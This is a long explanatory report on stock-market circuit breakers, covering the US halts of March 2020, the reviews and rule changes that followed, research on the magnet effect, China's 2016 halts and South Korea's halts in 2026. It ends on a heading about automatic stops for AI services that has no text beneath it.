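| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
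| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Over the weekend before 9 March, deaths in Italy rose and several members of Congress went into quarantine. Saudi Arabia announced that it would pump more oil, and the price of Brent crude fell by as much as 30 percent. S&P 500 futures dropped 5 percent overnight, the most that CME allowed at the time outside regular trading hours. The stock market opened at 9:30 and halted a little over four minutes later. Prices rose after trading resumed, and the index's loss narrowed to 5.5 percent at one point, but it ended the day lower than when the halt began.

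On 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07 percent below the previous close, less than a percentage point short of another halt. Trading did halt the next day, and much as on Monday, the index partly recovered after the reopening and then fell further. On Friday 13 March the index gained 9.3 percent.

The 18 March halt was the only one in the middle of the day. Prices rose at first, began to slide at about 10:45, and reached the threshold two hours later. They kept falling after trading resumed, then recovered nearly half the day's loss by the close. That evening the NYSE announced that it would close its trading floor from 23 March because of the virus.

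On all four days, the index later traded below the level at which the halt began. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts, and economists disagree about whether such halts help.

### One second after the open

On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. Futures still fell to their 5 percent limit overnight, and on Monday the S&P 500 crossed the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened, when the great majority of its stocks had not yet completed an opening auction on their listing exchange.

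The index could show such a fall so early partly because S&P Dow Jones Indices had changed how it calculates the index. After the disorderly opening of 24 August 2015, the company began to use prices from all venues, so a stock trading anywhere could move the index even if its listing exchange had not yet held its opening auction. Under the older method, the halt on 16 March would probably have come later.

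It is hard to see what investors could have learned during the 15-minute halt, since they had already had more than 65 hours after Friday's close to think about the news. Many had also been trading before the open. The S&P 500 fund SPY traded across a range of about 10 percent before 9:30 that morning, compared with an average of 0.66 percent in January. For a stock that had not opened, the halt only delayed the opening auction by 15 minutes. That also limited the harm, since few investors were cut off from a market they had already been using.

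Trading resumed at lower prices. The index recovered some of its loss during the day, then fell again in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. It closed down 12 percent. Trading would have continued even if the loss had reached 13 percent that late, because the 13 percent halt does not apply from 3:25 p.m. onward.

A task force of exchanges, FINRA, CME, regulators and trading firms discussed whether the market should be able to halt so early. The group had formed in late 2019, before the pandemic, and about 45 people attended each of its ten meetings in 2020. It considered three alternatives:

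- starting the halt rule at 9:45
- raising the threshold for the first 15 minutes
- skipping the 7 percent halt if futures had already fallen that far before the open, and stopping trading only at 13 percent

After 9 March, several members doubted the value of such early halts, but they changed their minds as more halts followed. The task force kept the rule because the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day and traders now knew how the halts worked. It also pointed out that alarming news could break at 9:29, too late for anyone to have absorbed it overnight.

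The point about 9:29 is the strongest of these arguments. The familiarity argument is weaker because it would justify keeping almost any rule that had been used a few times. But there was no sudden shock at the open in March 2020, since futures had already hit their limit overnight before each of the three early halts.

### What the exchanges measured

In September 2020 the SEC's director of trading and markets asked the exchanges and FINRA for a fuller study. They formed the Working Group, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. The exchanges were therefore judging their own rules, with advice from firms that trade under them. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Its data support the finding of no harm much better than the finding that the halts calmed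 the market.

The study compared the four halt days with January 2020, before the pandemic affected US markets, and with the other trading days from 24 February to 1 May, which show what trading was like in a turbulent spring without a halt. The Working Group also divided securities into S&P 500 stocks, other Tier 1 company stocks, Tier 1 funds, Tier 2 company stocks and Tier 2 funds.

Neither period shows what happens when the index falls 7 percent and trading continues, because every fall of that size under the 2012 rules has caused a halt. The closest substitute is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 percent and trading continued, but this study groups it with the other days in the turbulent period.

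**Auctions.** Trading volumes are good evidence that the reopening auctions did not collapse, as would be likely if the halts had scared buyers away. For stocks that had already opened, the reopening auctions were somewhat smaller than a normal opening auction, as one would expect so soon after the opening. On the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together traded about as many shares as the opening auctions of January. On 16 March, when most stocks had not opened before the halt, the reopening auctions alone were about that size. These volumes are weaker evidence that the auctions met demand, because January was a quiet month and far more investors wanted to trade in March.

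The Working Group also found that firms' trades for their own account, a rough sign of market making, made up a smaller share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, though the share generally grew from one halt to the next until 18 March. In almost every group of securities, the five firms that had traded most in January had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones. The Working Group took this as a sign of how important the most active firms are. It also means that a reopening could go badly if one or two of them had technical trouble that day. The SEC added that the data did not show which of these firms' trades were their own and which were customer orders they were passing on.

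Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and every other security within 30. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March. By then traders had been through three halts, and all the stocks had traded that morning, so they had recent prices to work from.

The Working Group measured volatility as the second-to-second movement in the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Volatility was higher on the halt days than in either comparison period, and it fell after the reopening. The report is inconsistent about how far it fell. According to the analysis, volatility settled near the level of the turbulent period, and only funds came close to January's level, with brief jumps around midday on 12 and 18 March. According to the conclusions, it settled at levels similar to January's.

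A return to January's level would mean that the market was calm again within hours of a 7 percent fall, while a return to the level of the turbulent period would mean only that the rest of the day resembled other bad days that spring. The analysis is the better source because it describes the data group by group. The NYSE repeated both versions in its July 2021 proposal, which the SEC published for comment.

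In 2022 the SEC called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three halts came so soon after the open that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Volatility in US stocks is also normally highest at the open and falls through the morning, so it would probably have dropped without a halt. The study's charts showed volatility rising in some cases. For example, Tier 2 securities appeared more volatile after the three morning halts than in the first five minutes of trading.

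The SEC accepted that the halts caused no apparent harm. That is a reasonable reading of the auction and reopening data, but none of the measures covers harm to people who needed to trade during the 15-minute halts.

Only the midday halt on 18 March allows a proper look at the market just before trading stopped. From 12:50 to 12:55, ending a minute before the halt, the number of shares available at the best bid and offer was about the same as in January for most groups of securities. At about 1:30, after the reopening, that number dropped for Tier 2 securities, but it was back to normal by 2:00.

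SEC staff had raised a similar problem with the October 1997 halt, which stopped trading while the exchanges and brokers were coping well. The index had fallen much further on 18 March 2020, and the wider economy was in far more danger, but judging by the figures, the halt seems to have interrupted a market that was falling but still working.

After the reopenings, many individual stocks soon hit their price bands and paused. On three of the four days, most of these pauses came from prices rising too fast, which suggests that many reopening auctions had set prices too low. On 18 March, rises and falls caused about equal numbers of pauses. The most pauses followed the halt of 16 March. S&P 500 stocks that had not opened before a halt were more likely to pause afterwards than those that had. Auctions seem to have produced less reliable prices when there was no earlier trading to guide them.

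NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange used widening collars in their reopening auctions for exchange-traded funds, but Nasdaq did not use them after market-wide halts. Funds without the collars were more likely to pause again, both within five minutes and within 30. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds, but it is consistent with August 2015, when reopenings without such collars led to repeated pauses. Nasdaq has since adopted them.

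The Working Group also checked whether the 2016 repair to the day's first reference price had backfired, since the previous day's close is badly out of date on a morning when the whole market is down 7 percent. The group counted 101 single-stock pauses on 9 and 12 March, 31 of which came within 30 seconds, early enough for an old closing price to be the cause. But 15 of those 31 stocks had opened with a trade, so their bands did not depend on the old price. The old price could therefore have caused at most 16 of the 101 pauses, which supports the group's view that the repair did little damage.

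### Where the stop was not automatic

The stock exchanges received the halt messages properly and stopped trading shares on time. The weak points were in the markets connected to shares.

CME staff halt index futures by hand, and each time they did so about a minute after the market-wide halt began. In the meantime, traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures contracts and options on futures. CME let those trades stand.

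Trading in share options was supposed to stop when the halt messages arrived, and it did in nearly all of about 900,000 series. (A series is an option contract on a particular share, with a particular exercise price and expiry date.) But over the four halts about 5,000 trades went through late, about 4,800 on Nasdaq's six options exchanges and about 180 on two run by the NYSE. The exchanges cancelled them under their rules for obvious errors.

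The late trades were few, but the difference in treatment could hurt someone. If a dealer sold options in the minute after a breach and bought futures to cover the risk, the options exchange would cancel the options sale, while CME would let the futures purchase stand. The dealer could not sell the futures until trading resumed.

CME staff learn of a breach on a conference call run by the NYSE. The call worked well partly because everyone could see the halts coming. Futures had been falling all night before three of the halts, and the fourth followed a two-hour slide. On each of the four days, the NYSE opened the line before the threshold was reached and kept it open until every security was trading again. The call included the stock and futures exchanges, FINRA, the two regulators and the clearing houses that settle trades. A fall as fast as that of 6 May 2010 would leave little time to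 get people on the line, and futures could keep trading for more than a minute after the breach. The MWCB Working Group's four recommendations did not include connecting CME to the data feed that stops trading everywhere else.

Exchanges also differed in what they allowed during the halt. Three of Cboe's stock exchanges accepted new orders throughout. The fourth, BZX, rejected new orders in the securities it lists until five minutes before the halt ended. The trading firms on the Working Group reported some early confusion about when they could enter or cancel orders and how the auction collars worked. The confusion eased after the first halt.

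### Repairs to futures and testing

On 12 October 2020, at the task force's request, CME raised the overnight limit on stock index futures from 5 percent to 7 percent and added a narrower moving limit of 3.5 percent. Under the old rule, once futures were stuck at 5 percent, their price could not show whether shares would open 6 percent down or 10, and so whether a halt was likely. Now that the overnight limit matches the stock market's halt threshold, futures stuck at 7 percent are a warning that the stock market may halt almost at once. The Working Group also considered lowering the stock threshold to 5 percent instead, but rejected this because earlier thresholds near that level had proved too low.

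CME also changed the restart, so index futures now resume ten minutes into a 7 or 13 percent halt, five minutes before shares can. Traders entering orders for the reopening auctions can then see a live price for the market as a whole. But futures are the main place to sell during those five minutes, so they could fall further than they would if shares were also trading, much as they did in October 1987 when the link between the two markets broke. No market-wide halt has yet tested the new sequence. The Working Group left the halt at 15 minutes, in part to avoid changing its length and the futures restart at the same time.

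Nasdaq's options exchanges changed their systems to remove the delay that had let late trades through.

The remaining repairs concerned halt tests. The data processors already ran four a year, and each exchange had to join at least two, but participation was mostly optional for brokers and trading firms. Since 2018, the NYSE had required its most important member firms to join one test a year. The Working Group wanted every exchange to adopt that rule and to have firms confirm that they could receive the halt and restart messages and then send orders in their usual way.

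The 20 percent halt, which closes the market for the day, has never been triggered. While preparing for a 2019 test of the morning after such a halt, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening. They also found that the processor for NYSE-listed stocks would have rejected the official closing prices that listing exchanges sent it during the halt. The exchanges and the processor fixed both problems in March 2020, the same month the S&P 500 came within eight percentage points of the 20 percent threshold.

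### From pilot to permanent rule

On 2 July 2021 the NYSE asked the SEC to make the halt rules permanent without changes, adopting the Working Group's conclusions as its own. The SEC received no comments on the proposal.

In its *Order Instituting Proceedings to Determine Whether to Approve or Disapprove*, dated 30 September 2021, the SEC noted that the proposal contained no plan for checking whether the thresholds, index and hours still made sense as markets changed. It also noted that the NYSE would require its member firms to take part in tests but had not required itself to do so. The SEC asked whether methods from other fields, such as cybersecurity, could help assess a mechanism whose real use is so hard to simulate.

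This was a sensible question, given how long the exchanges had left the 1988 thresholds to go out of date.

Four days later SEC staff met eleven representatives of exchanges and trading firms, four of whom had advised the Working Group. According to *Meeting with Exchange and Industry Representatives Concerning Market Wide Circuit Breaker Proposal* (Cohen, 2021), they discussed a duty to report to the SEC after any halt or "near miss" and whenever a listing exchange changed its reopening auctions.

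The NYSE put a version of this into its amended proposal in February 2022, and the SEC approved it on 16 March, two days before the pilot was due to expire. The permanent rules have the same thresholds, index and halt lengths as the pilot, with these added duties:

- After any market-wide halt, the exchanges and FINRA must send the SEC an analysis and recommendations within six months.
- After a market fall of more than 5 percent, or a change to how an exchange reopens after a halt, the Working Group must review the rules. It has to report to the SEC only if it recommends a change.
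- The NYSE must take part in every industry-wide test, and its member firms must tell it about any halt messages that they could not process.

Other exchanges then copied the rules. NYSE Chicago, for example, filed its version on 30 March, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022).

The review after a 5 percent fall is the most useful addition, because halts happen too rarely for anyone to learn much from them alone. But the group need not produce a report if it recommends no change, so outsiders may never learn what it looked at.

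### No halt since

No US market-wide halt appears to have occurred since 18 March 2020. The market probably came closest on 4 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell about 6 percent after the US government announced sweeping tariffs. The fall was roughly one percentage point short of triggering a halt, but large enough to require a review.

In November 2026 the S&P 500 stayed further from the 7 percent threshold. On 5 November it fell 4.36 percent to 7,353.73, its largest one-day fall since 4 April 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026). It closed some 200 points above that day's threshold of about 7,151. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure and possible new regulation after the midterm elections. On 20 November the index fell another 3.7 percent, according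 to AP's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

Other countries' halts did fire that autumn. Brazil's stock exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes on 26 October after investors reacted badly to President Lula's re-election. It was the first such halt there since the pandemic, according to Estadão Conteúdo's *B3 aciona 'circuit breaker' e suspende negociações por 30 minutos* (2026). On 6 November, hours after Wall Street fell 4.36 percent, the South Korean exchange halted its main market as technology shares kept falling, according to Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

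## Do halts calm a market or speed up the selling?

The Brady report argued that planned halts would calm investors by giving them time to think. Many economists worry that a halt can speed up selling in the minutes before it, because anyone who sees that trading is about to stop has a reason to sell at once, and that selling brings the halt closer. The claim that prices fall faster near a threshold than they would without one is called the magnet effect. A falling market that reaches its threshold does not prove this claim, because the market might have fallen that far anyway.

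### Why a threshold might attract prices

In Subrahmanyam's (1994) model, traders who fear a halt trade earlier. *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers* (Kim, 2026), a master's thesis from the Korean university KAIST, describes this as the first theoretical model of the effect.

Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day and plans to sell 100,000 shares an hour, slowly enough not to push the price down. The index is down 6 percent, and trading will stop if the decline reaches 7 percent. The manager does not know at what price the market will reopen. Selling everything now means accepting a worse price, but it removes the risk of still holding shares when trading stops. Selling early becomes more attractive as the index nears the threshold. Other funds reason the same way, so volume and price swings grow, and a fall that might have ended at 6.5 percent reaches 7.

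This motive should be stronger when the halt is longer. A 15-minute halt does the fund little harm if it can still sell that afternoon, but a halt that closes the market for the day would leave it without the cash.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices fall even if nobody has a deadline. Their investors disagree about how well shares will do, and they adjust their holdings as news arrives. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, where Hui Chen is a professor, explains the main mechanism. It runs roughly like this:

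1. During a halt, investors cannot change their holdings, whatever the news. Owning shares is therefore riskier than in an open market, especially for optimists who own a lot of them.
2. As a halt approaches, these owners want to hold fewer shares.
3. Somebody has to own every share, so the price must drop until less optimistic investors are willing to take the extra ones.
4. Investors know that this drop will come at the threshold. They mark shares down in advance, and by more as a halt becomes more likely.
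5. Bad news now lowers prices for two reasons: companies are worth less, and a halt is closer. Prices therefore swing more widely, which makes a halt more likely still.

The possibility of a halt also lowers share prices somewhat on ordinary days. Near the threshold, prices fall below what the shares are worth, so buyers willing to wait can expect higher returns.

Chen and his co-authors could measure the effect of the halt exactly because they solved the model both with and without the rule, which is impossible in a real market. In the model, investors' overall welfare depends on how much of their trading usefully shares risk and how much is speculation. The model omits the clogged order systems and unpaid debts that led regulators to introduce halts in 1988, so it is better evidence of a halt's harms than of its benefits.

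### The test on S&P 500 futures

Market-wide halts are too rare to test the model directly, so Chen and his co-authors used every trade in the E-mini future from 2013 to 2020. For each short interval, they calculated how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold, which they called the "distance to circuit breaker". They then checked how prices and trading changed as the distance shrank.

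The results broadly matched the model. As prices neared a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large moves were more often downward, and trading was heavier than usual.

This design has the advantage of using thousands of ordinary hours instead of four halts, but most of those hours were far from any threshold. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell 6 percent or more on only five days between the start of the price bands in 2013 and early 2021, all of them from 9 to 18 March 2020. The evidence on the last percentage point before a halt, where the effect should be strongest, therefore comes almost entirely from that period of extreme market stress.

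The distance to a threshold is also hard to separate from the size of the day's fall. For most of the day, a market 2 points from the 7 percent threshold has fallen 5 percent, and markets are usually more volatile after large falls, with or without a halt rule. One way to separate the two effects is to compare volatility just before and after 3:25 p.m., when the 7 and 13 percent halts stop applying. The nearest threshold then jumps to 20 percent, but the day's fall stays the same. If the threshold itself drives volatility, the market should become calmer at that moment on a day of heavy losses.

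Kim repeated the test on two Korean index futures, using minute-by-minute data up to May 2025. The KOSPI 200 covers large companies, and the KOSDAQ 150 covers smaller, mostly younger ones. Kim compared minutes of the same day and allowed for the tendency of volatility to change after weeks of falling prices.

Volatility rose by about 0.09 percentage points for each percentage point closer to the threshold in KOSPI futures, where it averaged 0.7 percent, and by about 0.15 points in KOSDAQ futures, where it averaged 1.1 percent. Within the last percentage point, volatility in KOSDAQ futures seemed to rise much faster, but this result was only weakly significant after Kim accounted for the similarity in volatility from one minute to the next. KOSPI futures showed no significant acceleration.

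Kim also found that each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the odds of the price falling in the next minute by 2.2 percent in KOSPI futures and 2.7 percent in KOSDAQ futures. These effects are statistically significant but small. A 50 percent chance of a fall when the KOSPI is unchanged on the day would rise to about 54 percent just before the index reaches the 8 percent threshold.

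Kim interprets this as support for a magnet effect that is stronger in the market with fewer buyers and sellers near the current price. The difference between the two markets is the more persuasive evidence, since a rush to sell should move prices further in a thin market.

### What four days can show

The MWCB Working Group used the March 2020 halts to argue against a magnet effect. On all four days the S&P 500 fell further after trading resumed but never reached a 13 percent decline, and on 11 March its decline reversed at 6.07 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold. The group concluded that the market had found its own level regardless of the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. One member, who had sat on the 2016 subcommittee that wanted a 10 percent threshold, changed their mind after seeing the data.

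This argument does not address the magnet effect, which would make prices fall faster on the way to 7 percent but would not make them stop there. The 7 percent halt can happen only once a day, so after it ends nobody has reason to fear it for the rest of the day.

The evidence on the 13 percent threshold is no better. The index came closest to it on 16 March, but its low, a fall of 12.18 percent, probably came in the last 35 minutes of trading, when the 13 percent halt no longer applied and there was no nearby threshold to attract prices.

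The market's reversal on 11 March counts against a strong magnet effect, but it is only one day. On four of the five days when the market fell at least 6 percent, the fall reached 7 percent. Judging whether that is unusual would require knowing how often a 6 percent fall became a 7 percent fall before the 7 percent threshold existed.

Three of the halts also came too soon after the open for much of a rush to sell shares to develop. Only the halt of 18 March followed a long approach to the threshold, and liquidity just before it was close to normal. That is evidence against a magnet effect, but also against the need for the halt. Chen, who thinks halts can amplify volatility, agrees that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 neared the threshold that month. He told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

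Four days are too few to settle the matter. They rule out a magnet effect so strong that every large fall ends in a halt, but not one that deepens a bad day's fall by half a percentage point. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold because there are no data on it. The theory predicts the strongest pull there, because reaching that threshold closes the market for the day.

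### Calmer after the halt?

In May 2022, the World Federation of Exchanges, a global trade group, published a paper which found that the March 2020 halts had worked, according to the federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The paper compared trading before and after each halt in two groups of companies, the smallest in the S&P 500 and those just outside it. On average, returns steadied after the halt, the excess of sell orders cleared, and prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders held back from aggressive orders instead of rushing to sell.

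The two groups of companies behaved alike, which suggests that index membership and index-tracking funds made little difference. But this comparison cannot show what the halts did, because trading stopped in both groups. The main result compares trading before and after the halts, and extreme selling usually eases with time anyway. The exchanges also have a stake in the answer, since they run the halts. The finding about aggressive orders is more useful, though it covers very little trading because three halts came so close to the open.

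*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in something affected by an event with the change in something unaffected over the same period. Just after reopening, prices were more volatile than the comparison implied they would have been without the halts, and the gap between bid and offer was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that, overall, the halts helped stabilise the market after a rough start.

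More buying of badly hit stocks is the best evidence that the halts did some good, and it fits what the Brady report suggested, that a halt would let bargain hunters step in. But the comparison behind this evidence is weak. A market-wide halt stops every US stock, so the unaffected group has to come from other days or other markets, which differ in more than the absence of a halt.

The two papers seem to disagree about volatility, but both may be right, because trading after a halt can be calmer than in the chaotic minutes before it and still more volatile than on a similar morning without one. This also fits the exchanges' own data, which the SEC found inconclusive on volatility.

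### Evidence from single stocks

Single stocks reach their limits far more often than whole markets do, so researchers have more cases to study. Much of the research concerns daily price limits, which are common in Asia. A daily limit keeps that day's price within a fixed distance of the previous close, and investors can usually still trade at the limit if someone will take the other side.

In *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) examined ordinary shares with price limits of 10 percent either way on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2000 to 2011. They found a cooling-off effect, not a magnet effect, as prices neared the limit.

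Stocks hit the lower limit on 44,216 occasions, counting each stock at most once a day, and about 76 percent of the time they opened even lower the next day. After stocks hit the upper limit, the price kept rising about 64 percent of the time. If the limits had mainly stopped overreactions, most prices should have bounced back. More likely, they often delayed moves that would have happened anyway. A trading pause that ends in an auction, as in the US, holds prices back for less time.

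Wan and colleagues also describe two studies of Taiwan that found a magnet effect. One followed 345 stocks in 1998 and 1999 and found that prices sped up towards the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. The other used trades in 439 stocks in 2000 and found the effect in both directions. According to Kim, the effect was stronger in stocks where fewer traders had good information about the company. The first study's result fits poorly with the idea that panic selling drives the effect, since the effect was strongest among buyers.

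Sifat and Mohamad (2020) reviewed 33 empirical studies of the magnet effect published between 1997 and 2019, and by Kim's account 21 of them supported it. The studies cover different rules in different countries, and journals may be more willing to publish papers that find an effect, so the count is better evidence that the effect can happen than that it usually does.

Kim also cites a study of South Korea's short pauses in single stocks. The pauses reduced volatility, but prices took longer to reflect some information. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that firms that normally quote prices were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one stock. That makes sense, because a dealer can use the rest of the market to hedge and to judge what a paused stock is worth, but can do neither when the whole market stops.

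### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016, after share prices fell sharply the previous year. A 5 percent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The rule took effect on 4 January and closed the market that day. It closed the market again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the open, and regulators then dropped it.

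On both days the index's loss grew from 5 to 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. The 2016 subcommittee that advised the SEC cited the episode as evidence that traders had rushed to sell before the market closed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to adjust to news, and increased volatility and speculation.

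Other studies give a more mixed picture. One that Kim summarises found more sudden price jumps in Chinese index futures near the threshold, but no significant rise in volatility or in the chance of a fall. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looks at stocks that rose to their upper limits while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of the upper limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. Buyers hurrying to trade before a closure would explain why these stocks rose faster, whereas bad news about the economy would explain only why most stocks fell faster. There were few such stocks, so this is suggestive at best.

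China's experience looks very different from that of the US in 2020, and the design of the rules may explain much of the difference:

| Rule | First halt | Next halt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5%, 30 minutes | 7.1%, closed early | 2.6 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | 2 points |
| US since 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 6 points |
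| South Korea since 2015 | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 7 points |

An investor who returned to the Chinese market after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would end trading until the next day, and so had a strong reason to sell immediately. US investors in 1997 were in nearly the same position, and SEC staff suspected that fear of being locked in had sped up the selling before the market closed early. In March 2020, investors returned to a market that could fall another 6 percentage points before a second halt, which would last only 15 minutes.

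This fits both models, in which a halt does harm because people cannot trade. It would also explain why the Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. But China differed in other ways. Individual investors did most of the trading, and they could not sell a share until the day after they bought it. Chen's explanation is that Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so a 5 percent threshold was too tight for ordinary news.

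### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has provided far more evidence in 2026 than any country had before. Its exchange halts trading when the KOSPI, the main share index, stays at least 8, 15 or 20 percent below the previous close for one minute. The first two levels stop trading for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction follows. The third ends trading for the day. The rule halted the KOSPI market six times between its introduction in December 1998 and the end of 2025.

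The first halt of 2026 came on 4 March, during a crisis between the US and Iran, and the second on 9 March, when oil prices surged. According to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026), the exchange halted trading again on 8 June, and then twice in one week, on a Monday and a Friday. Two more halts followed on 7 and 13 July. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the halt of 29 July as the eighth of the year, and Yonhap counted the halt of 6 November as the tenth.

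On 23 November the KOSPI fell again and was down 5.11 percent at 11:34 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The drop was too small for a halt but triggered South Korea's "sidecar", which holds back automated basket orders for five minutes, as the NYSE's old one did. The Korean trigger is a 5 percent move in KOSPI 200 futures that lasts at least a minute. By 23 September the sidecar had interrupted KOSPI trading 49 times in 2026, compared with 26 in 2008, according to Im's *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026).

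The timing of some halts is evidence against a strong magnet effect. On 9 March the KOSPI opened 5.7 percent down and took an hour and a half to reach 8 percent. On the Friday in June, the sidecar came at 11:12 a.m. and the market-wide halt 58 minutes later. In China, by contrast, the last 2 percentage points took minutes. On 6 November the halt came three minutes after the open, which left no time for a slow build-up.

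Some Korean market officials do see a magnet effect, mainly in the sidecar, a five-minute suspension. They believe investors rush to place orders before it starts and that orders pile up while it lasts (Lee 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). On 29 July, a sidecar early in the day was followed by further losses and then a market-wide halt. But the same sequence would occur even if the sidecar had no effect, because a market that falls 8 percent usually has to fall 5 percent first.

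Prices often recovered somewhat after the halts. On 9 March the loss had narrowed to 6.49 percent by 2:30 p.m., according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026). On 7 July the index closed down 4.9 percent, but lost another 5.4 percent the next day.

*Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (Financial News, 2026) found that the KOSPI rose the day after nine of the first 12 halts since 2000. A fair coin would land heads at least nine times in 12 tosses about 7 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a rebound. It is even weaker evidence that the halts caused one, because markets often bounce after a very large fall. The article also described the pattern as fading.

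The halts did not prevent a collapse over a longer period, but they were not designed to. The KOSPI closed at about 8,930 the day before the halt on that Friday in June. Before trading began on 23 November, it stood at about 4,460, half its earlier level.

The search for a cause has focused on a new kind of fund that multiplies the daily move of a single stock. Funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the chipmakers that dominate the index, began trading at the end of May, and five of the first seven halts came afterwards. A fund that doubles the daily move has to sell after a fall. If it has 100 won of investors' money and 200 won of exposure to the stock, a 10 percent drop leaves it with 80 won of money and 180 won of exposure. To get back to double, it must sell 20 won of exposure, on a day when others are selling too.

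An analyst at Yuanta Securities told Financial News that earnings and changes in investment banks' ratings had set off the July fall, but that these funds, derivatives and selling by foreign investors had amplified it. In August the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) announced stricter rules, including a practice trading session for new investors in such funds. The rules did not end the large falls, as the halt of 6 November shows, but they may have made them less frequent.

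Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee in July that the market had become so overheated that "some correction was inevitable," and he blames neither the halts nor the funds. The index had risen steeply by then, and several of the halts followed bad news about chipmakers or spending on artificial intelligence, which would have hurt Korean shares under any halt rule.

### Why the cause is so hard to find

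South Korea's experience shows that a simple count of halts proves little about whether they calm a market or speed up the selling. Markets with many halts also have many large falls, and this pattern would appear in the data whether the halts were a symptom of the falls, a cause or a partial cure.

Researchers cannot compare a day with a halt to an identical day without one, because a halt fires on every day that qualifies and the remaining days are all milder. When a decline stops at 6 percent instead of reaching 7, something also turned prices around, perhaps good news or a large buyer, and that would probably have changed the rest of the day too.

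If the models are right, a halt rule also changes behaviour on days when it does not fire, because investors who know about the threshold trade differently long before the market reaches it. Days without a halt therefore do not show how the market would behave without the rule. Comparing the years before and after a rule began can also make the rule look more effective than it is, because regulators usually introduce halts after a crash, when volatility tends to fall anyway.

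Comparing countries has a similar weakness, because China and South Korea differ from the US in their investors, selling rules and index makeup as well as in their thresholds.

The most promising new evidence may be the 2026 data from South Korea, where the KOSPI probably fell almost 8 percent on many days without reaching the threshold. There are now ten halts and a larger number of near misses under the 8 percent rule. Researchers could compare how fast prices fell between, say, 6 and 8 percent under that rule with how fast they fell over the same range before June 2015, when the threshold was 10 percent. The comparison would have to allow for the new funds and faster trading, but it would test the effect of the threshold and not just that of the size of the fall.

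### Designs that would weaken the pull

Economists who believe in the magnet effect mostly want to redesign halts, not abolish them. Chen's first recommendation is to base the threshold on how much a market normally moves. A threshold that is too tight stops trading after ordinary bad news and brings investors close to a halt more often. In South Korea, Chen's approach would mean a threshold well above 8 percent in a year when 5 percent moves in futures were common. But regulators would then be loosening the rule just when the public was most anxious about falling prices.

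Chen also thinks that price alone is a poor trigger and that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down. SEC staff reached a similar view after the 1997 halt, which stopped a market that was functioning well. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt triggered by volatility instead of a price level, which would be easier to automate than looking for such signs. In its model, this trigger reduces the magnet effect.

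However, investors would find a volatility trigger harder to predict than a price threshold. That would make it harder to sell ahead of a halt, but also harder to plan for one, and the Brady report's case for halts relied on traders planning for them. A sharp recovery might also set off the trigger, as happened with the single-stock price bands after the March 2020 halts.

Hong Kong avoids the halt for its major stocks. If an order would trade too far from the price five minutes earlier, the exchange lets trading continue for five minutes within a fixed band, according to Lee. Sellers can still sell if they find a buyer inside the band, so they have less reason to hurry. But if the right price is outside the band, they may find no buyer and be nearly as stuck as in a halt.

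## What automatic stops exist or are proposed for AI services?

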